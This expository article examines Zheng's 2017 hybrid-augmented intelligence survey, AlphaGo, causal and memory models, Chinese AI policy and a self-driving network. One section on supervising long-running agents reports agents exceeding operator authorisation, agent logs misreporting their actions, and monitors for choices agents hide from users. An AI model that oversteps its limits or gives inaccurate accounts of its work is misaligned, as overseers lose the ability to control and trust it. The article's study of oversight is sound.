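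Zheng and his co-authors argue that the design improves answers and keeps AI from getting out of control. They also want to reduce human participation "as much as possible", which at first seems to conflict with keeping control.

The two aims are compatible up to a point. A doctor who reads 200 scans instead of 1,000 can spend five times as long on each, and is less likely to get bored and miss something. But some researchers with a similar starting point want people to do more. *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (Akata, Balliet and colleagues, 2020) proposes systems that augment people instead of replacing them, and explicitly aims to go beyond human-in-the-loop machine learning. The machines would explain their reasoning and challenge people's thinking, and people would correct the machines. People would stay busy in such a team, whereas in Zheng's loop they have less and less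 to do as the system improves.

The safeguard weakens as the system improves. Because people's answers go back into training, the doubtful cases might fall from 200 in 1,000 to 20, and then to 2. A person who judges 2 cases in 1,000 is still part of the system, as the definition requires, but gets little practice and has little reason to stay alert. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists declining vigilance after a run of accurate outputs among the ways human reviewers fail, along with accepting wrong advice from an apparently authoritative system and not stepping in when the system meets an unfamiliar case. The paper rejects keeping a human merely "ceremonially" in the loop.

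A more basic problem is that the machine's own confidence score determines when a person checks its output. This works if the score is low when the machine is wrong. It fails in the third row of the table, where the machine is wrong but its confidence is high, and human control matters most in such cases.

A confidence score is also the wrong measure for control because it estimates whether an answer is right, not whether an action is allowed. Suppose someone asks a program to free up space on a computer. The program may correctly calculate that deleting a folder of old photographs will almost certainly work, but that score doesn't reflect whether the owner wants to keep them.

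The claim about control is fair enough for a program that only labels scans, mainly because such a program can't do much. Its worst confident error is a wrong label, which a doctor may still catch when the patient fails to recover. Most applications people had in mind in 2017 were closer to this than to a machine that acts by itself for hours.

### Supervising agents that work for hours

An AI **agent** is a system that can use tools to take actions, such as running programs, sending messages or buying things on a website. A single job may take it hundreds of steps, each depending on the ones before. If an agent took 1,000 steps and a person needed ten seconds to approve each one, the approvals alone would take almost three hours. In 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases in which agents went beyond what their operators had authorised, so how to supervise them is a practical question.

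Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what users do, based on the company's programming agent, Claude Code. The agent's median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this to mean that they had moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in.

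The data also include something close to Zheng's hand-over. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping, at 35% of stops, was to offer a choice between approaches, while 11% were to ask for approval before an action. Anthropic concedes that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. The data come from one company, which used its own model to classify them, and they end in early 2026.

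Asking people to approve every step is also a poor safeguard. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) reports a test that Anthropic published that August. In each session, one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Of the 1,053 paid developers who took part, only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic said that its auto mode, in which automated checks do most of the approving, would have blocked 89% of those actions. However, the company was promoting auto mode at the time, and paid participants may care less about damage than people working on their own files. Willison finds the result believable because people get tired of clicking "OK", but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

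Checking the work afterwards is difficult too. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of 12 people each, using an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and read a log of every step. They and the agent still got the price of a family's annual aquarium passes wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. Another participant, who was ordering a pizza, believed a log entry saying that the agent had added three items to the cart, when the cart held only two.

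The researchers then designed a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it (g = −0.65 for time), but their accuracy barely changed (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right (g = 0.85). Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. With 12 people per study, the effect sizes are uncertain, though the result fits what the earlier experiments found about overreliance on AI.

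The log may not contain everything a supervisor needs to know. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether monitoring systems can find consequential choices that an agent made during a long job and never pointed out to the user. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if that person can see into the loop independently. The person in Zheng's scheme relies on the machine to select the cases to judge, and a person supervising an agent may also rely on the agent's account of what happened.

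*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people can't approve every action in a long chain. It recommends human decisions at defined points, which developers and operators would choose according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. An agent that proved reliable could face looser requirements. Under this rule, an agent about to delete a customer database would have to stop for a human decision however confident it was, whereas under the 2017 rule it would stop only if its confidence was low. The two rules work well together, since an agent can also ask when it is unsure about a small matter.

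*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that human oversight can impose significant burdens and undermine the main attraction of agents, which is that they work without people. It adds that emergency off switches and rollbacks may not help once an agent has done something irreversible. Zheng's aim of reducing human participation as much as possible is therefore reasonable for reversible actions, but much harder to defend for irreversible ones.

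## 2017: intuitive reasoning and the brain-inspired machine

When a person does less in Zheng's loop, the machine has to judge more for itself. The 2017 survey addresses this with the other form of hybrid-augmented intelligence, in which engineers embed a model of human thinking in the machine. Definition 2 describes it as new software or hardware that imitates the functions of the human brain and makes a computer better at perceiving, reasoning and deciding. For this approach, which they call cognitive computing, Zheng and his co-authors want more accurate models of how the brain senses, reasons and responds, and they single out causal models, intuitive reasoning and associative memory as the parts to build.

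"Imitates the functions" can be read strictly or loosely. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-inspired artificial intelligence research*, use a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr. Under this scheme, an engineer can copy the brain's hardware, copy how it represents and processes information, or only solve the same problem. For example, a chip made of artificial nerve cells copies the hardware, while a program that reaches a person's conclusions by quite different steps shares only the problem. Definition 2 seems to allow all of these, and if so, almost any successful AI program could meet it. The more interesting claim is that a machine needs something like the brain's way of working to reason well.

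### One task in six parts

Zheng and his co-authors divide cognitive computing into perception, attention, understanding, verifying, planning and evaluating. A task can start with any of these parts and use some of them several times. The system makes a guess from its existing knowledge, predicts what else should be true, checks the prediction, and corrects the guess until the task is finished.

As an invented example, suppose a program has to tell from a photograph whether a shop is open. Perception finds a glass door, a hanging sign, some shelves and two people. Attention narrows to the sign, which reads "Closed", and understanding produces a first answer, that the shop is closed. To verify it, the program predicts that a closed shop has no customers, but one of the two people is paying at the till. Evaluating marks the first answer as doubtful, and planning chooses to check where the camera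 stood. On a second look, the program finds the street on the far side of the glass. So the camera was inside, and the side of the sign that faces the street probably reads "Open", which fits with a customer paying.

This loop can use other evidence in the picture to catch mistakes made with high confidence, which a confidence score would miss.

The framework's weakness is that it lists the jobs but not how to do them. Verifying a prediction helps only if the prediction is useful, and a program could make thousands about one photograph, most of them pointless. Zheng and his co-authors rely on intuition to pick the few worth checking.

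### Intuition as a choice of where to start

The survey treats intuition as a fast process in which the mind selectively encodes, combines and compares information. The psychologist Robert Sternberg used the same three terms in his account of insight. In the shop example, selective encoding means noticing the sign and the street and ignoring the colour of the shelves. Selective combination means putting the two facts together to conclude that the sign is seen from behind. Selective comparison means relating this to the known fact that such signs usually have a different word on each side.

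The result goes into a **cognitive map**, an internal picture of the surroundings with positions, relations and likely events. (Zheng's group later applied the idea to self-driving cars.) Intuition then searches the map for the decision of least cost. Consider a woman walking home at dusk. The road takes 15 minutes. A path through the park takes 8 minutes if the far gate is open and 22 if it is locked, because she would have to turn back. If p is the chance that the gate is locked, the park costs on average

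8(1 − p) + 22p = 8 + 14p minutes

and is the better choice as long as p is below one half. A street plan gives her the distances, but the likelihood of a locked gate comes from experience, which is why the map has to include likely events. People rarely do this sum, of course. The survey's idea is that experience lets them act roughly as if they had.

In the computational version, intuition supplies the starting point of a search. Picture every possible answer as a place in a landscape, with its cost as the height. The machine looks for the lowest place by taking small steps downhill. For the function

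f(x) = x⁴ − 3x² + x

the slope at any point is 4x³ − 6x + 1, and a simple rule for each step is

new x = x − 0.01 × slope

At x = 2 the slope is 32 − 12 + 1 = 21, so the first step leads to 1.79 and the next to about 1.66. The steps shrink as the curve flattens, and the search stops near x = 1.13. At x = −2 the slope is −19, so the search moves the other way, to −1.81 and eventually to about −1.30, the lowest point of the curve.

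| Starting point | Height there | Where the search stops | Height there |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2 | 6 | x ≈ 1.13 | −1.07 |
| x = 1 | −1 | x ≈ 1.13 | −1.07 |
| x = 0 | 0 | x ≈ −1.30 | −3.51 |
| x = −2 | 2 | x ≈ −1.30 | −3.51 |

The two valleys meet at a ridge near x = 0.17. Intuition only has to pick which side of the ridge to start on, not find the answer itself. The middle rows show why this can be hard. Starting at x = 1 leads to the poorer valley, even though that point is lower than x = 0 and so looks like the better start. Good intuition has to estimate where a path ends up, because the height of the starting point can be misleading.

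A curve this simple doesn't require intuition, because three random starts between −2 and 2 would find the best valley about 90% of the time. Guessing stops working when the number of possibilities becomes too large, and the standard example is Go. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, give about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns per game, which makes roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, possible sequences of moves.

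### AlphaGo as a machine with intuition

Zheng and his co-authors saw AlphaGo as an example of this idea. In their view, its policy network acts as intuition by proposing a few promising moves, its value network estimates how good a position is, and a tree search checks both by looking ahead. The description in the paper by Silver and colleagues fits this view well.

They first trained the policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server, and it learned to predict the expert's next move 57.0% of the time in positions it had not seen. They then had the network play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted it to win more often. The improved network chose its moves without looking ahead, which is close to playing by feel, and won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations before each move.

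The value network estimates who will win from a given position, which the height of the curve could not show. When the researchers trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results. They solved this by training it on 30 million new positions, each from a different game that the program played against itself. A single evaluation was then nearly as accurate as playing the position out many times with the policy network, and took 15,000 times less computation.

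The tree search combines the two. At each step it follows the move with the highest score,

score = Q + bonus

where Q is the average result found so far after that move. The bonus is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability the policy network gave the move and N is the number of visits so far. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.40 and move B only 0.10, and take the constant of proportionality as 1. After nine visits with an average of 0.50, A scores 0.50 + 0.04 = 0.54. After one visit with a result of 0.56, B scores 0.56 + 0.05 = 0.61, so the search tries B next, although the network had preferred A by four to one. The influence of the first hunch fades as evidence accumulates. This is a better model of intuition than a starting point alone, because the search can recover from a bad hunch.

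One AlphaGo result supports Zheng's interest in human thinking. The policy network that had practised against itself won more than 80% of its games against the one trained only on human play, but AlphaGo played better when its search used the human-trained network. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while the self-trained network concentrates on a single best one. They also describe AlphaGo's approach as perhaps closer to human play than that of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, because AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions in its match against the European champion Fan Hui.

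Still, AlphaGo was not built on a theory of how Go players think. Its policy network learned from records of people's moves, which did not include their reasons. In Marr's terms, AlphaGo solved the same problem as human players, perhaps by a partly similar method, but the resemblance came from the training data.

### AlphaGo Zero and learning without people

In October 2017, eight months after the survey appeared, Google's AI company DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that starts from completely random play and learns only from games against itself, rather than from human data. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the program's single network, which takes the stones on the board and outputs a probability for each move (p) and an estimate of who will win (v).

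The important change is in how the network learns. In every position, the program runs a tree search guided by the current network. The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so the program uses the search's preferences, π, as the lesson for the next version of the network. It also records the winner of the game, z. Training then reduces the quantity

(z − v)² − (sum over moves of π × log p) + a small penalty on large weights

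Suppose the network gives two moves equal probability, but the search settles on a 70:30 split. The network also estimates v = 0.4 for the player to move, who goes on to win (z = 1). Without the penalty, the total is 0.36 + 0.69 = 1.05. If training moves the network to 70:30 and v = 0.8, the total falls to 0.04 + 0.61 = 0.65. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and that search produces better targets for training the network.

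In the survey, intuition gives the search its starting point, while in AlphaGo Zero the search also produces the intuition. After 36 hours of training, the program surpassed the version that had beaten Lee Se-dol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100 games to 0.

The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games, which is a fair test of whether intuition has to come from people. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero's intuition was excellent but differed from that of human players. It found many standard corner sequences by itself and later came to prefer variations that professionals had not known, yet it was slow to understand ladders, a capturing pattern that human beginners learn early.

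AlphaGo Zero still needed to search ahead to play at its best. A larger version trained for 40 days reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Its network alone, playing the move it rated highest, reached 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the complete AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui. AlphaGo Zero therefore still combined the fast proposals and slow checks in Zheng's account, but the experiment counts against the idea that the proposals need to be based on a model of human thinking.

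Network design mattered too. In a comparison on identical training data, a newer type of layer added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about another 600. But the researchers chose these designs because they played better, and none of them came from a theory of the brain. The brain-inspired program has better support in the history of the convolutional layers that AlphaGo's networks used, which look for the same small pattern everywhere in an image. According to Wang and colleagues, that line of work goes back to a 1980 network inspired by Hubel and Wiesel's studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys, so brain research did help, though decades earlier and in a very simplified form.

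A different reply is that Go is too easy a test. AlphaGo Zero knew the exact rules, so its search could try any move and see what followed, and every game ended with a clear result. It could also practise without limit, and it played 4.9 million games, far more than a person could in a lifetime. The complaint that machines need too many examples therefore still stood, at least for learning from scratch. That December, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) showed that the method also worked for chess and shogi, but those games have fixed rules and clear results too.

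*人工智能的回顾与展望* ("Artificial intelligence: review and future opportunities"), a 2018 review of Chinese AI research by Wu Fei, Yang Chunhua and colleagues, makes much the same objection, and Zheng is the fifth of its sixteen authors. It contrasts AlphaGo, which works with a closed set of possibilities and complete rules, with real decisions about economies or network security, where people never have all the facts. The review calls for models in which logic, induction and intuitive insight support one another. It describes learning by trial and error as exploratory and "led by intuition" (直觉牵引). But it discusses AlphaGo without mentioning AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind had announced five months before the review was submitted, so it leaves out the strongest evidence on where a machine's intuition can come from.

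### Reasoning models

Today's reasoning models extend the test beyond games. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before giving its answer. Developers train it by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and programming, and reward correct attempts. The model proposes next steps much as AlphaGo's policy network proposed moves, and writing out the steps partly serves as the search, since the model can abandon one approach and try another.

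This is good evidence that training can produce something like intuition in much wider fields than Go. The published training methods don't include a cognitive map or any explicit theory of how people think. But these models depend more on human knowledge than AlphaGo Zero did, because they start from a network trained on human writing. Even DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose name recalls AlphaGo Zero and which skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions, began as a network trained on an enormous amount of text. Reasoning models are therefore more like the first AlphaGo, which learned from human experts and then improved by practice.

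The car-wash question shows a limit of the comparison with AlphaGo, since some answers included the fact that the car had to be there and still recommended walking. In Go, the search can use the rules to check whether a line of play works. For an everyday question, the model has to check its own steps, and it may do so with the same faulty intuition that produced them.

*From Human Intuition to Causal Graphs* (2026) argues that AI systems fail this way on truly unexpected cases because of their architecture, not a lack of data, since they have no principled way to let fast intuition constrain slow reasoning. AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample to the general claim, because its network's proposals constrain its search in a precise way and the search corrects them in turn. The argument is stronger for open situations, where no fixed rules score the result, but there it needs an experiment showing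 that a system with the proposed design handles surprises better than an ordinary one with the same training.

Present evidence suggests that training is enough to produce intuition where practice is easy to get and results are easy to check. The case for a more brain-like design is strongest where experience is scarce or the right answer remains uncertain even afterward. Zheng's examples from medicine and public security often meet one of these conditions.

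### Causal models

Zheng and his co-authors also want machines to hold causal models, which represent what causes what.

A common cause is one thing that produces two others. Suppose it rains 20% of the time, and the road is wet and drivers have their wipers on exactly when it rains. Someone who sees a driver's wipers moving can be sure the road is wet, but if they switch on a parked car's wipers without checking the weather, the chance that the road is wet is still 20%. A system that has only learned which things occur together can't tell these cases apart, because wipers and wet roads go together in all its data. It therefore can't tell whether turning off the wipers would dry the road.

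When two independent causes share a common effect, learning about one can change the probability of the other once the effect has occurred. For example, a car fails to start if its battery is flat or its tank is empty. If each has an independent 10% chance, the car fails to start 19% of the time, and when it does, the chance of a flat battery is 0.10/0.19, or about 53%. If the driver then finds the tank empty, the chance of a flat battery drops back to 10%, because the empty tank already explains the failure.

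Causal models help intuition by showing which facts to check first. They also make some facts decisive. In the car-wash tests, for example, the need for the car should have settled the answer.

The idea has lasted better in research than in leading systems. The 2018 review criticizes deep learning for being unable to express causal relations. It recommends work on causal inference and on the Bayesian methods of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which use probabilities to reason with incomplete information. Researchers still propose causal graphs, as in the 2026 paper on intuition, but today's language models have no separate causal model that an engineer could inspect. They learn a great deal about causation from text, though how reliably they apply it varies with the wording of the question. A hospital that wants to know why a machine recommended a treatment has good reason to want an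 explicit causal model.

### Memory and the evolution of knowledge

The survey's remaining element is memory and the evolution of knowledge, meaning how a system's knowledge changes with experience. An ordinary neural network has no separate place to store facts, so it has to change its weights to learn something new.

Researchers at DeepMind had tried to separate the two, and the survey cites both of their designs. The **neural Turing machine** of 2014 connects a network, called the controller, to a table of memory slots. To read, the controller produces a key and compares it with the contents of each slot. It turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1 and reads the weighted average of the slots. If three slots hold 10, 20 and 30 and the weights are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the controller reads 9 + 1 + 1.5 = 11.5. Writing works similarly, changing each slot in proportion to its weight.

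The answer is blurred so that the network can be trained. If the controller had to pick exactly one slot, a tiny change in its settings would usually leave the result unchanged and occasionally change it abruptly, so training would have no slope to follow. With weights, each small adjustment makes the result slightly better or worse, so the network can learn by itself what to store and where to look. The **differentiable neural computer**, the 2016 successor, also tracks which slots are free and the order in which it filled them, so it can follow a chain of stored items.

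This suits Zheng's purposes because the memory is associative, so part of an item is enough to retrieve the rest. Wu Fei and colleagues list association by content among the main features of memory in the brain, along with distributed storage, changeability and a close link between remembering and processing. Their source for that list is a 1998 dissertation from Zheng's university on associative memory in neural networks. They value the neural Turing machine because it lets a system use knowledge beyond its current input.

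Neither machine became a standard part of large AI systems, though the weighted lookup did. The Transformer applies a similar lookup to the text it has already processed. It is hard to credit the neural Turing machine with that, because machine translation researchers were developing similar lookups at about the same time. Developers also give language models simpler forms of outside memory, such as searchable documents or a file of notes that the program can reread.

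Most of the memory solutions the survey cited did not last, but the larger problem is still open. *Machine Memory Intelligence* (2025) points out that training updates all of a model's parameters from its overall error, which takes a great deal of data and computing power and can make the model forget earlier knowledge. The model also uses every parameter each time it answers. A notes file avoids some of these problems, but a model does not learn from reading its notes the way a doctor learns from a difficult patient.

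### Brain-like chips and later work

Definition 2 includes hardware, but according to the 2018 review, brain-like computing need not copy the human brain, consist of a chip that simulates nerve cells, or completely replace conventional computers. The review calls IBM's 2014 TrueNorth chip, which simulated a million nerve cells on 65 milliwatts of power, impressive but on the wrong track. It argues that TrueNorth stayed too close to biology by using cells that build up charge and then fire a pulse, and that this approach could not scale up to valuable applications. It also doubts the European Union's project to simulate a brain. The project had reproduced about 30,000 cells of a young rat's cortex and matched some laboratory observations, but in the review's view, a biologically realistic state may not do anything useful.

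These may well be Zheng's own views, since the review cites a 2016 article on brain-like computing that he wrote with Ren Pengju and Chen Badong. But the review has sixteen authors, and nobody outside the group can be sure who wrote which passage.

The review also estimates how much computing power it would take to simulate a whole brain. It assumes 10¹¹ nerve cells with 10⁴ connections each, firing ten times a second, which gives 10¹⁶ connection events per second. At 100 calculations per event, that comes to 10¹⁸ calculations per second, about 30 times the lower figure the review gives for the Chinese supercomputer Tianhe-2. Supercomputers have since passed 10¹⁸, but none of them thinks like a person, so speed was evidently not the main obstacle, and nobody knows how the brain works in enough detail to simulate it.

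Since then, Zheng's colleagues have advocated this side of the program more visibly than he has. Xue Jianru, who co-wrote the survey, was lead author of a 2022 journal editorial that kept the division into human-in-the-loop and cognitive-computing forms (Xue, Hu and Li (2022), in *Human-machine augmented intelligence*). The 2026 chapter *Human–Machine Hybrid Augmented Intelligence* renames the cognitive-computing form "brain-inspired" and still lists "Intuitive AI" among its keywords, but its abstract gives no result showing what an intuitive AI does better.

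Chen Badong, who also co-wrote the survey, is the corresponding author of *Recent advances and future prospects in brain-inspired artificial intelligence research*. Chen is affiliated with a national laboratory at Xi'an Jiaotong University named after Zheng's idea of hybrid-augmented intelligence, and the first author, Yang Shuangming, is at Tianjin University. Yang and colleagues argue that the brain learns continuously, generalises quickly and uses little power, while deep learning is resource-intensive and adapts poorly. They also cover chips that compute inside or beside the memory. Conventional computers spend much of their energy moving numbers between memory and processor, which are not separate in the brain.

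Other Chinese scientists still hope that neuroscience will improve the algorithms as well. The abstract of a talk on a Chinese Academy of Sciences site, *脑科学与类脑人工智能* ("Brain science and brain-inspired AI"), proposes borrowing the brain's varied cell types, feedback connections, modular layout, wiring that changes with activity, and ways of consolidating and erasing memories. It recommends networks of pulse-firing cells, which the 2018 review had faulted in TrueNorth, as the natural framework for this.

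Wang and colleagues, who favour brain-inspired research, concede that deep learning is becoming less like the nervous system and that many experts no longer think machines have to think like people to be intelligent. Brain-like hardware is easier to justify by its low power consumption, because a chip that does the same work on less electricity is useful whether or not it reasons like a person.

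## From 2017: national policy and self-driving cars

On 20 July 2017, five months after the survey appeared, China's cabinet, the State Council, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan made hybrid-augmented intelligence a heading in state policy and set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. According to Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), Wang Zhigang, a vice-minister of science and technology, listed human-machine collaboration among the features of the new generation of AI.

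### What the plan took up

Four specialists in Chinese technology policy translated the plan into English in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). They use several English versions of the term, including "hybrid enhanced intelligence" and "blended and enhanced intelligence", so a search for Zheng's exact phrase will miss the relevant passages.

The plan's goals include progress in hybrid intelligence by 2020 and major breakthroughs in it by 2030. The goals for 2025 include AI that can learn autonomously, but not hybrid intelligence. The plan assigns work on hybrid intelligence at three levels.

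| Level | Tasks listed under hybrid intelligence |
|---|---|
| Theory | Systems with a human in the loop; coordination between brains and machines; intuitive reasoning and causal models; associative memory and the evolution of knowledge; robots that cooperate through the cloud |
| Technology | Frameworks for cognitive computing; new computing architectures; driving shared by person and machine; learning while in use |
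| Platforms | Supercomputing centres; online education; "human-in-the-loop" driving brains; risk assessment for industry; safe operation of nuclear power plants; test facilities for shared driving |

The theory row covers both of the survey's forms of hybrid intelligence and lists the same components, a match too specific to be a coincidence.

The plan names no authors, and Zheng may not have written this part of it. Its overall framework most likely came from Pan Yunhe of Zhejiang University. In their 2018 review, Wu Fei, Zheng and their colleagues described AI's new stage as five shifts: towards learning from big data, towards combining different media, from machine intelligence to human-machine hybrid intelligence, towards the intelligence of online crowds, and from robots to autonomous systems. The plan's first five lines of theory cover the same subjects in the same order. For this list,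 Wu and his colleagues cited two pieces by Pan, the earlier of them a 2016 article on "artificial intelligence 2.0". Zheng's survey, or the discussions behind it, most likely filled in one of the framework's five parts.

The plan also changed the purpose of the idea. Zheng and his co-authors had started from the claim that machines cannot completely replace people. The State Council wanted hybrid systems whose learning and reflection would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", mainly for economic growth, national security and competition with other countries. The plan requires all AI to be safe, reliable and controllable, but doesn't present hybrid intelligence as the way to achieve this. It also promotes joint military and civilian use of all the platforms, including the hybrid ones.

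The government supported both shared and automatic driving. It placed shared driving under hybrid intelligence, and automatic driving for cars, ships and trains under autonomous systems. A laboratory could therefore win support whether or not it expected vehicles to keep human drivers.

### The laboratory and the degree

The Chinese Association of Automation set up a committee on hybrid intelligence at a meeting in Xi'an from 31 July to 1 August 2017, according to Xi'an Jiaotong University's *The Specialty Committee of hybrid intelligence established in Xi'an* (2017). Its chair was Xue Jianru, a co-author of the survey, and one of its five deputy chairs was Sun Jian, chief scientist of the computer-vision company Megvii. Zheng had earlier become president of the association. The meeting opened 11 days after the plan's release, so preparations had probably begun before the plan came out.

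In 2018 Xi'an Jiaotong University hosted the first China Symposium on Cognitive Computing and Hybrid Intelligence. More than 600 people from over 130 universities and research institutes and 30 companies attended, according to the university's *First China Symposium on Cognitive Computing and Hybrid Intelligence held in Xi'an* (2018). One of the organisers was the university's National Engineering Laboratory for Visual Information Processing and Application, whose name reflects Zheng's earlier work on vision.

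By April 2025 the university also had a National Key Laboratory of Human-Machine Hybrid Augmented Intelligence. Xi'an Jiaotong University's *XJTU launches educational intelligent agent platform* (2025) lists the laboratory as a joint developer of Jiaoxiaozhi, an AI platform for teachers and students launched on 30 April. Neither announcement gives the laboratory's founding date.

The platform runs on open-source models, with paid access to closed models for special tasks. The 2017 plan listed online education under hybrid intelligence, so the laboratory was carrying out one of the plan's tasks, but with a kind of model not anticipated in the survey.

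The teaching programme also grew out of the State Council's plan. In April 2018 the Ministry of Education published an action plan for universities, available in English as CSET's *AI Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education*. It opens by stating that its purpose is to carry out the State Council's plan. In March 2019 the ministry approved the first undergraduate degrees in AI, at 35 universities including Xi'an Jiaotong. Xi'an Jiaotong University's *XJTU attends WAIC in Shanghai* (2025) credits the university with pioneering China's first such programme. It may have been the first to teach one, but the ministry approved its degree at the same time as those of the other 34 universities.

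Zheng's part in the teaching is much better documented than his part in the plan. He led a project on training AI specialists that won a first-place prize for graduate teaching in the 2022 national awards, according to Xi'an Jiaotong University's *XJTU wins another national prize* (2023). He also leads the AI section of the 101 Plan, a Ministry of Education programme to improve core university courses. On 18 July 2025 his group released its results, which included a core curriculum, a training plan for AI degrees and a strategic research report, according to Xi'an Jiaotong University's *Ministry of Education's 101 Plan accomplishments in industrial intelligence released at XJTU* (2025). The 12 core textbooks include *Introduction to AI* and *Computer Vision*. Zheng proposed an alliance of universities to develop the courses further.

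The programme has a political side. The title of the prize-winning project begins with an emphasis on "value shaping", and the university's president, Zhang Liqun, hopes the textbooks will produce graduates who combine patriotism with innovation. The textbooks may spread Zheng's influence further than his survey did if universities across the country adopt them.

### A driving network with a map inside

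Zheng's group tested its ideas most directly in driving. In the same month as the survey, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) proposed a network that combines a cognitive map with a memory of the last few moments. Zheng is the last and corresponding author of their paper, *Brain Inspired Cognitive Model with Attention for Self-Driving Cars*.

Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid the faults of two existing designs. In the older one, the car builds a detailed description of the road and applies rules written by engineers. The engineers can inspect every stage, but the system doesn't learn. In the newer end-to-end design, a single network learns to turn the camera image directly into a steering angle by imitating human drivers. It learns well and may keep the car safely on the road, but it can't follow an instruction such as "take the next exit".

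Their network uses three cameras, one for the car's own lane and one for the lane on each side. A convolutional network reduces each image to five numbers. Four mark where the two lane lines, extended if necessary, cross the top and bottom edges of the image. The fifth is the height in the image at which an obstacle appears.

Simple geometry then turns these positions into metres. On a flat road, an obstacle looks closer to the horizon the farther away it is:

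distance = f × H / (rows below the horizon)

Here f is the focal length in pixels and H is the height of the camera. With invented but plausible values of f = 160 and H = 1.5 metres, the numerator is 240. An obstacle 12 rows below the horizon is then 20 metres away, and one 6 rows below is 40 metres away. At that range, an error of one row changes the estimate to 48 metres (5 rows) or about 34 metres (7 rows).

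The assumption of a flat road is a weak point. If the car brakes and its nose dips by one degree, everything in the picture moves up by nearly 3 rows. The obstacle at 20 metres then seems to be about 26 metres away, just when the car most needs an accurate distance. The large driverless taxi services run by Waymo in the United States and Baidu in China also use lidar, which measures distance directly by timing laser pulses. Chen and colleagues preferred cameras alone because people drive by sight. Tesla makes the same argument, but people also use a lifetime of other knowledge to interpret what they see.

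The results go into the cognitive map, along with the state of the car and its driving intention. A short set of rules determines the intention. If the navigation instruction is to stay in lane and the road ahead is clear, the car stays. If something is too close, the car moves into the left lane if it is clear, otherwise into the right lane if that is clear, and otherwise it brakes. If the navigation instruction is to change lanes, the car does so when the target lane is clear.

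Chen and colleagues wrote these rules by hand, although they criticise the older design for its handwritten rules. The rules also make the car brake and stay where it is if the navigation system directs it left and the left lane is blocked, even when the road ahead is empty. The map holds one distance per lane, to an obstacle in front, so it doesn't show a car coming up fast from behind. The paper's definition of the cognitive map includes pedestrians and traffic lights, but none of the five numbers is specifically for them.

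The last stage is a **recurrent neural network**, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries some information forward. The type used here, called long short-term memory, has gates that control what it carries. Leaving out some details, each memory value changes like this:

new memory = keep × old memory + admit × new information

The network learns to set "keep" and "admit" between 0 and 1 according to the situation. Suppose the memory holds 0.8, meaning the car has been drifting to the right, and a new image suggests −0.2, a slight drift to the left. With keep = 0.9 and admit = 0.5, the memory becomes 0.72 − 0.10 = 0.62, so one odd image doesn't reverse the steering. Chen and colleagues call this selection over time "attention", but it differs from the weighted lookup in a Transformer.

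After three such layers, the network outputs a sequence of steering angles, each based on the recent past as well as the current image. It learned to steer from records of human driving. Traffic rules set the speed separately.

Chen and colleagues compare the convolutional part to the brain's visual cortex and the recurrent part to its motor cortex. The comparison explains little about the design, since they took the layout of their convolutional layers from DAVE-2, one of the end-to-end systems they wanted to improve on. Their more useful change was to put a readable map between the two parts, so that an engineer can see what the car has detected and a person or a navigation system can give the car instructions.

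### What the experiments found

The group recorded more than ten hours of driving in a converted Chery Tiggo, on city roads and highways, by day and night and in varied weather. They labelled 43,621 images by hand. Human drivers rarely let a car point far away from its lane, so the recordings contained few examples of how to recover. The researchers created more examples by transforming real images to look as if the camera had been facing another way, which again assumes a flat road. This brought the collection to 146,980 images.

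They first tested how well the network marked the free space in a lane. Its F₁ score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, was between 95.6% and 99.0% in every condition. For lane lines, they compared their network's precision with that of an earlier method by Nan and colleagues, which fits line segments using knowledge about space and time. Precision is the share of detected lines that were in the right place.

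| Conditions | Chen and colleagues | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Moderate city traffic | 96.2% | 97.7% |
| Heavy city traffic | 96.1% | 95.4% |
| Difficult light | 95.8% | 100.0% |
| Night | 90.7% | 99.4% |
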